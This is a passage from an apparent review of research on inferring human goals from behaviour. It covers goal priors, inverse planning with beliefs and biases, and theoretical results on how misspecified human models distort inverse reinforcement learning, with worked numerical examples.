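The researchers tested the method on 354 goals by having it choose the correct goal from between two and eight goals in the same scene. It beat chance for every number of options and in every scene. On goals held out from the fitting, it gave participants' shots about 2.4 times the probability they would have under random shooting (geometric mean). The improvement is modest, partly because the method assumes that people were trying to score as highly as possible, when some may have deliberately shown a range of outcomes.

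The study shows that programs based on people's own descriptions of their goals can help explain how they play. It provides no evidence about a prior over programs, because the researchers gave every goal on the list the same probability. They also didn't compare programs with a simpler kind of reward.

### Searching an endless list of goals

The physics study supplies a short list of goals, but a grammar produces infinitely many, and a learner cannot plan for each one to see whether it explains the behaviour. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people solve this problem by letting what they see bring a few goals to mind, and then rejecting those that don't make sense.

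They tested the idea with a game called Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and observers guess which. The available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the round. After each move, the model does the following:

1. It proposes a few words by completing part of a word already on the table, using statistics about which letters follow each other.
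2. It works out how someone spelling each word would plan, and gives more weight to words that explain all the moves so far.
3. It updates the weights of its earlier guesses in the same way, then randomly keeps a small number of guesses, favouring those with high weights.

If the blocks read "ink", the word "pink" comes to mind easily. But if the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p", they bury a block they would need for "pink", so that word loses most of its weight. The second step also divides each word's weight by the probability of proposing it, so that a word doesn't gain an advantage just from being easy to think of.

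One hundred people played, with 50 seeing each of the 16 rounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much each model's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Guesses from | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Proposals filtered by planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact Bayesian inference over every word | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 |
| Other people | 0.44 |

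The combined model fits people's guesses best, but only slightly, and people still resemble each other noticeably more than they resemble any model. The pattern across rounds is more persuasive than the averages. In rounds where a likely-looking word made no sense given the moves, people and the combined model were considerably more accurate than proposals alone. In rounds with a misleading start, people held on to their early guesses, which exact inference does not predict.

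The experiment also suggests that a prior based on accurate data from one setting can be wrong in another. The obvious prior for English words, how often people use them, fitted participants' guesses substantially worse than a much flatter version. People seem to expect a wider range of words in a word game than in ordinary writing.

### Inferring values from other values

Behaviour can only reveal preferences that a person has had occasion to act on. Most people have never had to remove a scorpion from their bedroom, but we can easily guess that they would want to if they found one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that we can guess this because people value many things for their effects on other things. A learner that knows someone values their health, and that scorpions can harm it, can infer that they would not want one in their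 bedroom.

The proposal separates the intrinsic value of an outcome $o$, written $r(o)$, from its total value, $V(o)$. If $o$ affects the outcomes $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the simple version of the formula comes to

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[V(x_i)-V(\neg x_i)\big]\big[P(x_i\mid o)-P(x_i\mid\neg o)\big]$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −10 and not having it 0. She believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 0.3 to 0.1, and she rates the injection itself at −0.5. Being vaccinated is then worth $-0.5 + (-10)\times(0.1-0.3) = 1.5$ to her. If she learned that she was already immune, its value would fall to −0.5 and she would stay at home.

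A learner that sees Miriam get vaccinated might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would recommend vaccination even if she were already immune, and it would have no reason to expect her to avoid a colleague with flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL is prone to this mistake because it represents people's values with a utility function, which can show that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second.

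This criticism is partly unfair, because IRL already distinguishes the reward of a state from the value of an action that leads there. If the state includes whether Miriam has flu, the learner can put the reward on staying healthy and derive the value of the vaccine by planning. The difficulty is that her behaviour would look the same if she valued the vaccine for its own sake, or if her employer required it. To choose among these explanations, the learner needs a prior about which things people value for their own sake, as well as information about what Miriam believes about vaccines.

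If a person's beliefs are false, the two kinds of value can conflict. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they wrongly think it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke. The paper is a philosophical argument with no experiment.

### Does copying people recover their goals better?

Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, conclude from Velez-Ginorio and colleagues' results that IRL should express reward functions as combinations of parts, to match the goals that people demonstrate. There is good theoretical reason to hope this would work, because a prior that matches the true distribution of goals gives the best results on average if the model of human behavior is right. A grammar prior would therefore be a good choice if people's goals follow something like the grammar's probabilities.

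Most of the psychological evidence is about which goals people attribute to others, or which goals sound human, rather than how people represent goals. A model can match those judgements by making the same mistakes as people. Of the five versions of the combined model in Block Words, the one that kept only two guesses at a time was the most similar to people, with an overlap of 0.354, but also the least accurate, giving the true word an average probability of 0.153. The version with ten guesses was slightly less similar to people, at 0.342, but gave the true word an average probability of 0.183. These versions differ in how thoroughly they search, not in their prior, but changing the prior could also make a model more similar to people and less accurate.

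*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on recovering known goals. Its method infers the rules of a task, such as setting a dinner table, as a formula specifying what must always hold, which subtasks the person must complete and in what order. The inferred rules were more than 90% similar to the true ones, both in a synthetic task and in real table-setting.

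Shah and colleagues tried three priors over the order of subtasks. The strictest puts all the subtasks in a single sequence. The second allows several separate sequences, and the third allows branching, where one subtask must come before several others whose order doesn't matter. With three subtasks, these priors allow 6, 13 and 16 orderings. If the plate must go down before the fork and the knife, which can then follow in either order, only the third prior can represent the rule.

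The likelihood in this method counteracts a preference for short goals. Each extra condition that a demonstration satisfies doubles the likelihood, because a person whose goal lacked that condition would have been less likely to satisfy it by chance. If someone puts down the plate and then the fork, the goal "plate, fork, and plate before fork" is four times as likely to produce this as "plate" alone, because it has two more conditions.

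The result shows that a structured prior can recover structured goals from demonstrations. But the researchers gave the learner a lot of help by telling it every possible subtask and how to recognise when each was complete. Robots have since learned more open-ended goals in a similar way. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) infer goals as programs proposed by a vision-language model. They report success rates 34 percentage points higher than the alternatives after one demonstration and 28 points higher after three. Their system also tests and revises its guesses differently from the alternatives, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the prior.

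A proper test would give two learners the same human model and the same demonstrations from people with known goals. One learner would have a grammar prior and the other a simple prior over states or features. Both would then have to use what they had learned to act in a new setting. None of these studies includes that comparison. Davidson and colleagues ran into part of the difficulty when they tried to measure how much composition contributed to their game generator, because they could not think of a programming language without composition to compare against.

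## What do theory-of-mind models add to goal inference?

A theory-of-mind model lets a learner infer what a person believes and how they plan, as well as what they want. The learner can then recognise some actions as mistakes instead of treating them as evidence of preferences. These models' inferences closely match people's judgements about each other, but there is much less evidence that the models recover what real people want.

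### A walk to a closed café

Inverse planning treats behaviour as the result of a planning process and works backwards to the goals and beliefs behind it. Suppose a woman leaves her office to get a drink. There is a tea stall by the door and a café around the corner, out of sight, which is closed today. She walks past the stall to the café, finds it closed, comes back and buys tea. With invented numbers, a learner could interpret this as follows:

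1. The goal prior covers three possibilities: she prefers coffee to tea (probability 0.45), any hot drink will do (0.45), or she enjoys the walk around the corner (0.1).
2. The belief model covers what she thinks is true. She can't see the café from her office and it is usually open, so the learner gives a probability of 0.8 to her believing that it is open and 0.2 to her knowing that it is closed.
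3. The planner works out how likely she is to walk to the café under each combination of goal and belief. Suppose that the walk costs her 3 points of effort, that a coffee lover values coffee 5.2 points above tea, and that $\beta = 1$. If she believes the café is open, going there is worth 2.2 points more than stopping at the stall, and the Boltzmann formula gives a probability of 0.9. If she knows it is closed, going there is worth 3 points less, and the probability is about 0.05.
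4. Bayes' rule then runs backwards over all three:

$$P(\text{goal},\text{belief}\mid\text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal},\text{belief})\,P(\text{belief})\,P(\text{goal})$$

The learner gets the probability of a goal by adding up the results for both beliefs, then dividing by the total for all three goals. For the coffee lover, the sum before this division is $0.45\times(0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.05)$, or 0.33. Someone who enjoys the walk gains 1.4 points from it instead of losing 3, so she goes with probability 0.8 whatever she believes about the café.

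| Goal | Probability of the walk if she thinks the café is open | If she knows it is closed | Posterior with the belief model | Posterior if the learner assumes she knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers coffee | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Any hot drink | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Enjoys the walk | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last column shows what the learner infers when its model leaves out false beliefs. A coffee lover who knew that the café was closed would have had no reason to go there, so the learner concludes that she probably likes the walk. A robot assistant with this conclusion might lead her around the corner again tomorrow, while one with the belief model could tell her that the café is closed. With the belief model, the probability that she mistakenly thought the café was open also rises, from 0.8 to 0.94.

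### Which goal prior matches people's judgements?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested a version in which everyone sees everything, so nobody has false beliefs. Participants watched animated dots, described as intelligent aliens, move through simple mazes. In the first two experiments, the mazes had three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap in it. All the models used a Boltzmann-rational planner that prefers short paths, and they differed only in their goal prior:

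- Single goal: the alien heads for one place until it gets there.
- Changing goal: after each step, the alien may switch to another goal.
- Complex goal: the alien may visit one other place on the way to its final goal.
- Latest step only: the alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards. This rule of thumb is the changing-goal prior with the probability of switching set to 1.

In the first experiment, 16 people judged the alien's goal each time the animation paused. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted which way it would go from a new starting point. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with people's answers.

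| Goal prior | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Complex | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No single prior matched people's judgments best in every experiment. In the second experiment, the single-goal and complex-goal models could only give the same answer at every point on a path, while people's answers changed along the way. In the third, some aliens repeatedly detoured through the same place from different starting points. The changing-goal model treats each detour as a change of mind, so it doesn't predict another one. People and the complex-goal model both predicted another detour.

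Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum suggest that people use the behaviour they see to infer which kind of goal prior applies. In each experiment, the prior that best matched people's answers also gave the aliens' paths the highest probability. This applies the idea behind hierarchical priors to the type of goal instead of its weights.

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths made the goal clear. It did worse in cases like an alien that walked around the wall instead of through the gap. Going through the gap would have been the quickest way to goal B, so people rated goal A nearly twice as likely, even when the alien's latest steps fitted both, while the rule of thumb rated them about equally.

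The choice of goal prior also changed how rational the aliens seemed. In the first experiment, the best value of $\beta$ was 2 with changing goals and 2.5 with complex goals, but only 0.5 with single goals. When a model can't explain a detour by the alien's goal, it has to treat the detour as random. A learner with too simple a goal prior may therefore treat people's actions as careless when those actions serve goals it cannot represent.

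### Adding beliefs and bodies

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added false beliefs by replacing the MDP with a partially observable one, in which the person sees only what is in their line of sight and updates their beliefs as they move.

In the main example, a student looks for lunch on a campus with three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind a building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck was behind the building. The model made the same inferences, although the Mexican truck appears nowhere in the scene.

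Sixteen people rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 such scenes. In a second experiment, participants instead knew someone's food preferences and had to work out where three hidden carts were by watching that person search. The person's two preferred carts could be closed. If the person saw the north cart, went to look at the west one and then returned to the north, participants inferred that the favourite was in the west and the second choice in the north. This makes sense if the favourite was closed.

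The table shows correlations with people's judgements for the full model, two simplified versions and a formula based on the direction of movement.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs made the model worse at predicting judgements about desires as well as beliefs, as the café example would suggest. But the 73 scenes fell into only seven types, and within a type, the full model's predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings of desire, so the result for desires rests on less variety than the number of scenes implies. For beliefs, the formula based on movement did about as well as the full model. The model's priors over desires and beliefs were also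 close to uniform, so its success is evidence for the planner and the belief model but is little help in choosing a goal prior.

These agents are points on a grid, whereas people have hands, can drop things and get tired. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, built a planner for a simulated body. It chooses which block to pick up and with which hand, works out the arm's movement, and simulates how the blocks then move under gravity. The probability of a plan falls exponentially with the kinetic energy it takes. For example, pulling out a block so that the ones above it drop into place can take less kinetic energy than lifting each of them.

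Sixty people saw photographs of block structures. In some trials, they saw a hand reaching for a block and judged which of two final structures the builder wanted. In others, they saw the final structure and judged which of two first moves the builder had made. The model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.88 across both tasks. It did significantly better than the same planner without gravity, and also outperformed simple rules of thumb and a version of ChatGPT. People tended to answer faster when the model favoured one option more clearly (a correlation of −0.54 with response time).

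This is good evidence that people take physics into account when they interpret each other's actions, but not evidence about goal priors, because Shah, Saeed and colleagues made every goal equally likely and offered only two at a time. The participants were also unusually consistent, since the researchers recruited 83 people and excluded 23 for giving contradictory answers to repeated questions.

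### Agreeing with people or finding the goal

Like most studies of goals made of parts, these experiments measure how well a model matches people's judgments about others, not whether it recovers what the observed person wants. The researchers designed the paths of the aliens and the student, so there were no actual wishes to compare with the model's inferences.

Matching how people interpret behaviour is the right standard for a psychologist studying social judgement, or for an engineer who wants a robot to move in a way that people nearby will understand. But a robot that brings someone a drink needs to be right about what that person wants, even if most onlookers would be wrong. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out that our intuitive model of other people may be simpler than the way people actually act, just as our intuitive physics is simpler than real physics.

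The two standards are still related. People cooperate successfully every day, so their judgements about each other must often be right, and a model that reproduces these judgements will often be right too. The argument is weakest where people tend to misread each other, such as when they watch someone from another culture or someone with a disability that affects movement.

### Planners that make mistakes

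The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Several models therefore use a planner with a particular limitation instead, which lets the learner infer the limitation and the goal together.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) assumes that people can have false beliefs and that their preferences can change as a temptation gets closer. The usual formula for such inconsistency is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ minutes away by $1 + kd$.

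Suppose $k = 1$, a doughnut is worth 6 points and a salad is worth 10. From home, the doughnut shop is 6 minutes away and the salad bar is 9. The doughnut's discounted value is 6/7, or 0.86, and the salad's is 10/10, or 1, so the person sets out for the salad. At the door of the doughnut shop, the salad bar is still 3 minutes away. The doughnut is now worth 6 and the salad only 10/4, or 2.5, so the person buys the doughnut. With an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$, this reversal can't happen, because each minute of delay shrinks both values by the same proportion.

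A learner that assumes consistent planning will tend to infer that this person prefers doughnuts, while one that models temptation can allow for the possibility that they wanted the salad. If the person later takes a longer route to the salad bar that avoids the doughnut shop, that might support the second interpretation. But the temptation model also builds in a judgement that the plan made at home reflects what the person really wants, and some people would say that choosing the doughnut reflects it instead.

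In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that people search only a limited distance ahead, act on an incomplete plan and then plan again. Someone who wants to reach the café may therefore turn into a dead-end street that seems to lead there. A perfect planner would never do this, so under a standard model the wrong turn counts heavily against the café as the goal. If the person searches only a few steps ahead, the wrong turn is an ordinary mistake and may even be evidence for the café.

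### Simplified pictures of the task

People can also make mistakes because they have simplified the problem. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard she could reach through a building, but she doesn't notice that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A standard learner would infer that she prefers fast food.

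A person's simplified mental version of a task is called a construal. The learner represents it as a transition function $\tilde T$, which describes what the person thinks their actions will do, and infers it together with the reward:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid D) \;\propto\; P(D\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

Standard IRL is the special case in which $\tilde T$ always equals the true transition function.

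The researchers tested this with simulated walkers in three mazes. The solid blocks in the mazes had lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. One walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but treated the notches as walls. It reached the pink goal in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two, where the only way to pink was through a notch. The standard learner confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow. The learner that also inferred the walker's construal correctly inferred a preference for pink, because overlooking the notches explains both trips to yellow, while a preference for yellow does not explain the trip to pink.

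One hundred people then watched the same paths. For the walker who preferred pink but overlooked the notches, 70% correctly inferred the preference. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% did. In the version of the paper by Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), people's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the construal model and at 0.76 with the standard learner. Each correlation is based on only four data points, so the case of the overlooked notches is more convincing, because most people got it right while the standard learner got it wrong.

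Because the walkers were simulated, their true preferences are known, and the experiment can be scored by both standards. A model that matched the participants perfectly would give the true preference a probability of only 0.7 in the difficult case. The construal model succeeded at finding the true preference, but it had an easier task than it would with real people. The walkers either understood notches or ignored them, and the learner's list of construals included both possibilities. With real people, the designer has to anticipate the relevant misunderstandings, just as they have to anticipate the possible goals.

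### What people pay attention to

One way to avoid listing misunderstandings by hand is to predict them from the limits of attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver keeps only some objects in mind and plans as if the others weren't there. The probability of attending to a set of objects $C$ is

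$$P(C) \;\propto\; \exp\big(V(C) - |C| + \lambda\,n(C)\big)$$

where $V(C)$ is how well the resulting plan would really turn out, $|C|$ is the number of objects in the set, $n(C)$ is how many of them are of a certain type, such as patches of ice, and $\lambda$ is the driver's bias towards noticing that type. (The full model has a separate bias for each type.)

If $\lambda = -10$ for ice, the driver will probably notice a patch only if doing so improves the expected outcome by more than 11 points, of which 1 covers the effort of keeping the patch in mind and 10 offset the bias. In a simple driving game, the driver loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. A simulated driver with a bias of −10 drove over one patch of ice but avoided another. With a bias of −100, the driver drove over both and risked skidding into the parked cars.

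The method reverses IRL by assuming the reward is known and inferring the biases. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover those biases from 125 drives each. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car lowers the reward so much that drivers tend to notice it whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their driving.

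They also tested whether a standard IRL learner could explain inattention as a preference. They gave the learner the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how random and how patient the driver was. Even the best fit was poor. The real policy visited two patches of ice about equally often, while the learned one mostly visited only the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. However, the learner had few kinds of bonus to choose from. A reward that scored every action in every square separately could have imitated the driver more closely, but it would have been of little use on another road.

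In a more realistic simulator with ten scenes from recorded traffic, 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover the simulated drivers' biases. The researchers have not yet tried the method on human drivers or inferred the reward and the biases together. Both steps would be needed to show that modelling attention helps a learner infer what people want.

### Behaviour as a script

All these models assume that people pursue goals, even if they do so badly. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much everyday behaviour follows simple routines, such as "wait for the green light, then go". To predict what someone will do at a crossing, we don't need to know where they are going or what they believe.

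The ROTE method uses a language model to write short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions, then weights the programs with Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action per step. That action gets probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the other actions share the remaining $\varepsilon$ equally. With six possible actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the observed action gets probability 0.9 if the program predicted it and 0.02 if not. If two programs have equal priors, one that is right about all 20 observed steps is therefore favoured over one that is right about 18 by $(0.9/0.02)^2$, or about 2,000 to 1.

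In the main test, ten people moved around a grid of coloured blocks, acting out ten routines such as patrolling. After 20 steps, ROTE predicted their next actions more accurately than three alternatives: a network trained to copy behaviour, a language model asked directly, and an inverse-planning method that uses language models to propose beliefs and goals. It did about as well as 25 people who made the same predictions. ROTE's programs were also more accurate than the alternatives when a scripted agent moved to a new grid, though less accurate than they were in the original grid.

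The test suited scripts because Jha and colleagues had told the participants which routines to perform. ROTE was better than people at predicting some repetitive routines, such as moving in an L-shape, but people were much better when the routine had a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In a household simulator, ROTE beat the alternatives at predicting which tool a robot controlled by a language model would use next. Its predictions became significantly worse when the researchers required each program to follow a strict sequence of states, and they suggest that inverse planning may suit such tasks better.

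The woman may also have walked to the closed café because she follows a script, going there every day at eleven without thinking about whether it is open. A learner that considers only goals and beliefs would have to attribute this habit to a mistake or a fondness for walking. But the script "leave the office, walk to the café, order coffee" doesn't rank coffee against tea, so a robot couldn't use it to decide what to bring her when the café is closed.

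## How wrong is the inferred goal when the model of the human is wrong?

If a learner's model of how people act is badly wrong, learning from their behaviour can leave it further from their true goals than its prior was. Small errors in the model do limited damage when the learner considers only a few clearly different rewards, but this isn't guaranteed when it considers every possible reward.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

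Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose planning goes wrong in eight ways. They started from the Bellman update, the standard calculation for finding the best action:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

Changing different parts of this formula produces different kinds of mistakes. Softening the maximum makes the person's choices noisy, distorting $P$ makes them too optimistic or too confident of their control over events, and stopping after $h$ updates makes them plan only $h$ steps ahead.

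In one example, an agent moves around a five-by-five icy grid with holes and two rewards. A perfect planner detours around a hole to the larger reward, worth 4, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing, so its behaviour doesn't show which value the smaller reward has. A short-sighted agent that plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth nothing. A learner that knows how far ahead this agent plans can tell the two cases apart.

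Chan and colleagues also generated 20 random environments with ten states each and 64 possible reward functions. After 30 observed steps, seven of the eight kinds of mistake led to better inference than perfect planning, provided the learner knew the exact kind and degree of the mistake. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. These results use the best setting for each mistake, and extreme settings often made inference worse.

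The same thing happened in a simulated driving task, where the driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The learner considers four possible rewards, each with a different weight on speed. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the posterior gives to the true reward, so lower is better. It starts at 1.386 because the four rewards are equally likely at first.

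| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 |

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars no matter how much they value speed, so the learner finds out almost nothing about how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans fewer steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake the front car if they care enough about speed.

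### Worse than ignoring the behaviour

These gains disappear if the learner wrongly assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. In both the random environments and the driving task, Chan and colleagues found that this wrong assumption mattered far more than which kind of mistake the person made. In some cases the learner would have done better to keep its prior.

Suppose a far reward is worth 4 and a near one is worth 1, but the learner starts out thinking the near one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. The person is too short-sighted to notice the far reward, so they take the near one every time. With $\beta = 1$, and ignoring the distances, a Boltzmann-rational person would choose the near reward with probability 0.05 if it were worth 1 and 0.5 if it were worth 4. Each observation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 4 by about 10.5. After three observations, the learner's probability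 for the true value has fallen from 0.5 to less than 0.001. With the right model it would still be 0.5, because a short-sighted person takes the near reward in either case.

The model of the human didn't have to be perfect. In many of the tests, a learner that knew what kind of mistake the person made but was wrong about how strong it was still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann rationality. But every person in these experiments was simulated and had only one bias, while real people have several at once.

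### A bound on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of the human guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. They represent the reward with parameters $\theta$, such as feature weights, and measure its error by the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi^*/\tilde\pi)$ over the person's actions, where $\pi^*$ is the probability of an action under the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ is its probability under the assumed model.

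Their first result is negative and applies to continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

For example, suppose someone puts a cup on a shelf that runs from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ is close to 0 for people who prefer the left end and close to 1 for those who prefer the right. This person prefers the left, but is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to put the cup in one strip near the right end that is $10^{-15}$ wide. If the only demonstration falls in that strip, the learner concludes that they prefer the right. The model is still almost perfect on average, because the strip is so thin that it gets less than one cup in a million. The example is therefore unrealistic, since the learner would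 almost never see such a demonstration.

The positive result needs two assumptions. The data must single out one best-fitting reward, and the policies must be strongly log-concave in $\theta$. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, forms a dome that curves downwards by at least some constant $c > 0$ everywhere. The bound is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

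where the average on the right covers the states that the person actually visits. With plenty of data, the argument is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of $-\log\tilde\pi$ over the person's actions, so that the learner chooses the $\tilde\theta$ with the smallest $L$.

1. Because $L$ curves upwards by at least $c$, moving from its lowest point to $\theta^*$ raises it by at least $\frac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$.
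2. No model predicts the person better on average than the person's own action probabilities do. $L(\tilde\theta)$ is therefore at least $L_0$, the value for a perfect model.
3. The rise from $L(\tilde\theta)$ to $L(\theta^*)$ is therefore at most $L(\theta^*) - L_0$, which is the KL divergence in the bound.

(The printed proof drops a term that it treats as a KL divergence but that can have either sign. The argument above avoids that step.)

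The strength of the bound depends on $c$. Take a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with $\beta = 1$, where the unknown parameter is the difference in their values. $2/c$ is about 10 if the learner allows differences of up to 1 in either direction, but about 300 if it allows differences of up to 5. The increase is large because a person with such a strong preference nearly always makes the same choice, so their choices give little information about how strong the preference is.

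Log-concavity roughly means that if an action loses its appeal as a parameter rises, it can't regain it as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple example where this fails, a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They also bound the KL divergence for two particular mistakes, a wrong belief about the dynamics and a wrong discount factor. For discounting, the bound is

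$$\frac{2\,\lvert A\rvert\, R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*\rvert$$

where $\lvert A\rvert$ is the number of actions. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, this comes to 500. Modelling someone who always takes the same action as choosing at random among all five gives a divergence of only 1.6, so the bound has little practical value here.

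### How a tiny error can reverse a goal

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It measures the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies, after removing differences that don't affect the ranking, such as potential shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs.

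Let $f$ be the assumed human model and $g$ the person's real way of turning rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\varepsilon$-robust to $g$ if it meets these conditions:

- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The learner sees the behaviour $g(R_2)$ and infers $R_1$, so this limits its error.
- Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, their distance is also at most $\varepsilon$, so the learner would do well if its model were right.
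- Every policy that $g$ can produce is also possible under $f$.
- $f$ and $g$ are different.

They then characterise exactly which errors a model tolerates, assuming that any two rewards for which $f$ predicts the same behaviour rank all policies identically, as is true of the Boltzmann model. Under this assumption, $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to $g$ if and only if the person behaves exactly as $f$ predicts for some reward within $\varepsilon$ of their own. A wrong $\beta$ meets this condition because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

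A wrong discount factor fails the test, however small the error. Suppose someone can walk from their desk straight to the exit or go through the mailroom first. They get 1 point for the direct route and nothing for either leg of the detour. Their discount factor is 0.95, but the learner assumes it is 0.9.

A second reward also subtracts 90 points for entering the mailroom and adds 100 for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth $-90 + 0.9\times100 = 0$, the same as before. The second reward therefore fits the person's behaviour exactly as well as the true one, and the learner might choose it. But at the person's real discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worth $-90 + 0.95\times100 = 5$, so a robot planning with that factor would go through the mailroom.

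The extra terms are a form of potential shaping, which is harmless only if the discount factor is right. If the person's discount factor were 0.901, the same construction would work with a reward of more than 1,000 points and a penalty of nine tenths of that. Skalse and Abate prove that some such pair exists in every environment where actions make any difference. With the wrong discount factor, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

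They prove the same for wrong dynamics. In a variation on their example, a step to the right on an icy floor lands straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for each outcome. Another takes away 1 point for landing straight right and gives 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1 point per step. Someone who believes the floor is icy treats these rewards as the same, but on a dry floor a step to the right earns 1 point under the first and loses 1 under the second.

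### Why the two theories disagree

The results don't contradict each other, because they measure different errors and allow different rewards.

Hong and colleagues measure the squared error in the inferred weights, which can be small even when the robot's behaviour is completely wrong. If the true weight on distance from the laptop is 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004, but a robot with no other goals will move the coffee towards the laptop. Conversely, if the true weight is 10 and the learner infers 20, the squared error is 100 but the robot's best path is the same. Skalse and Abate criticise the measure for this reason, and prove that no continuous human model is robust, by their own measure, to arbitrary small changes in behaviour. Hong and colleagues' bound can still guarantee that the learner gets the sign of a strong preference right, for example when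 a weight is 2 and its error is at most 0.5.

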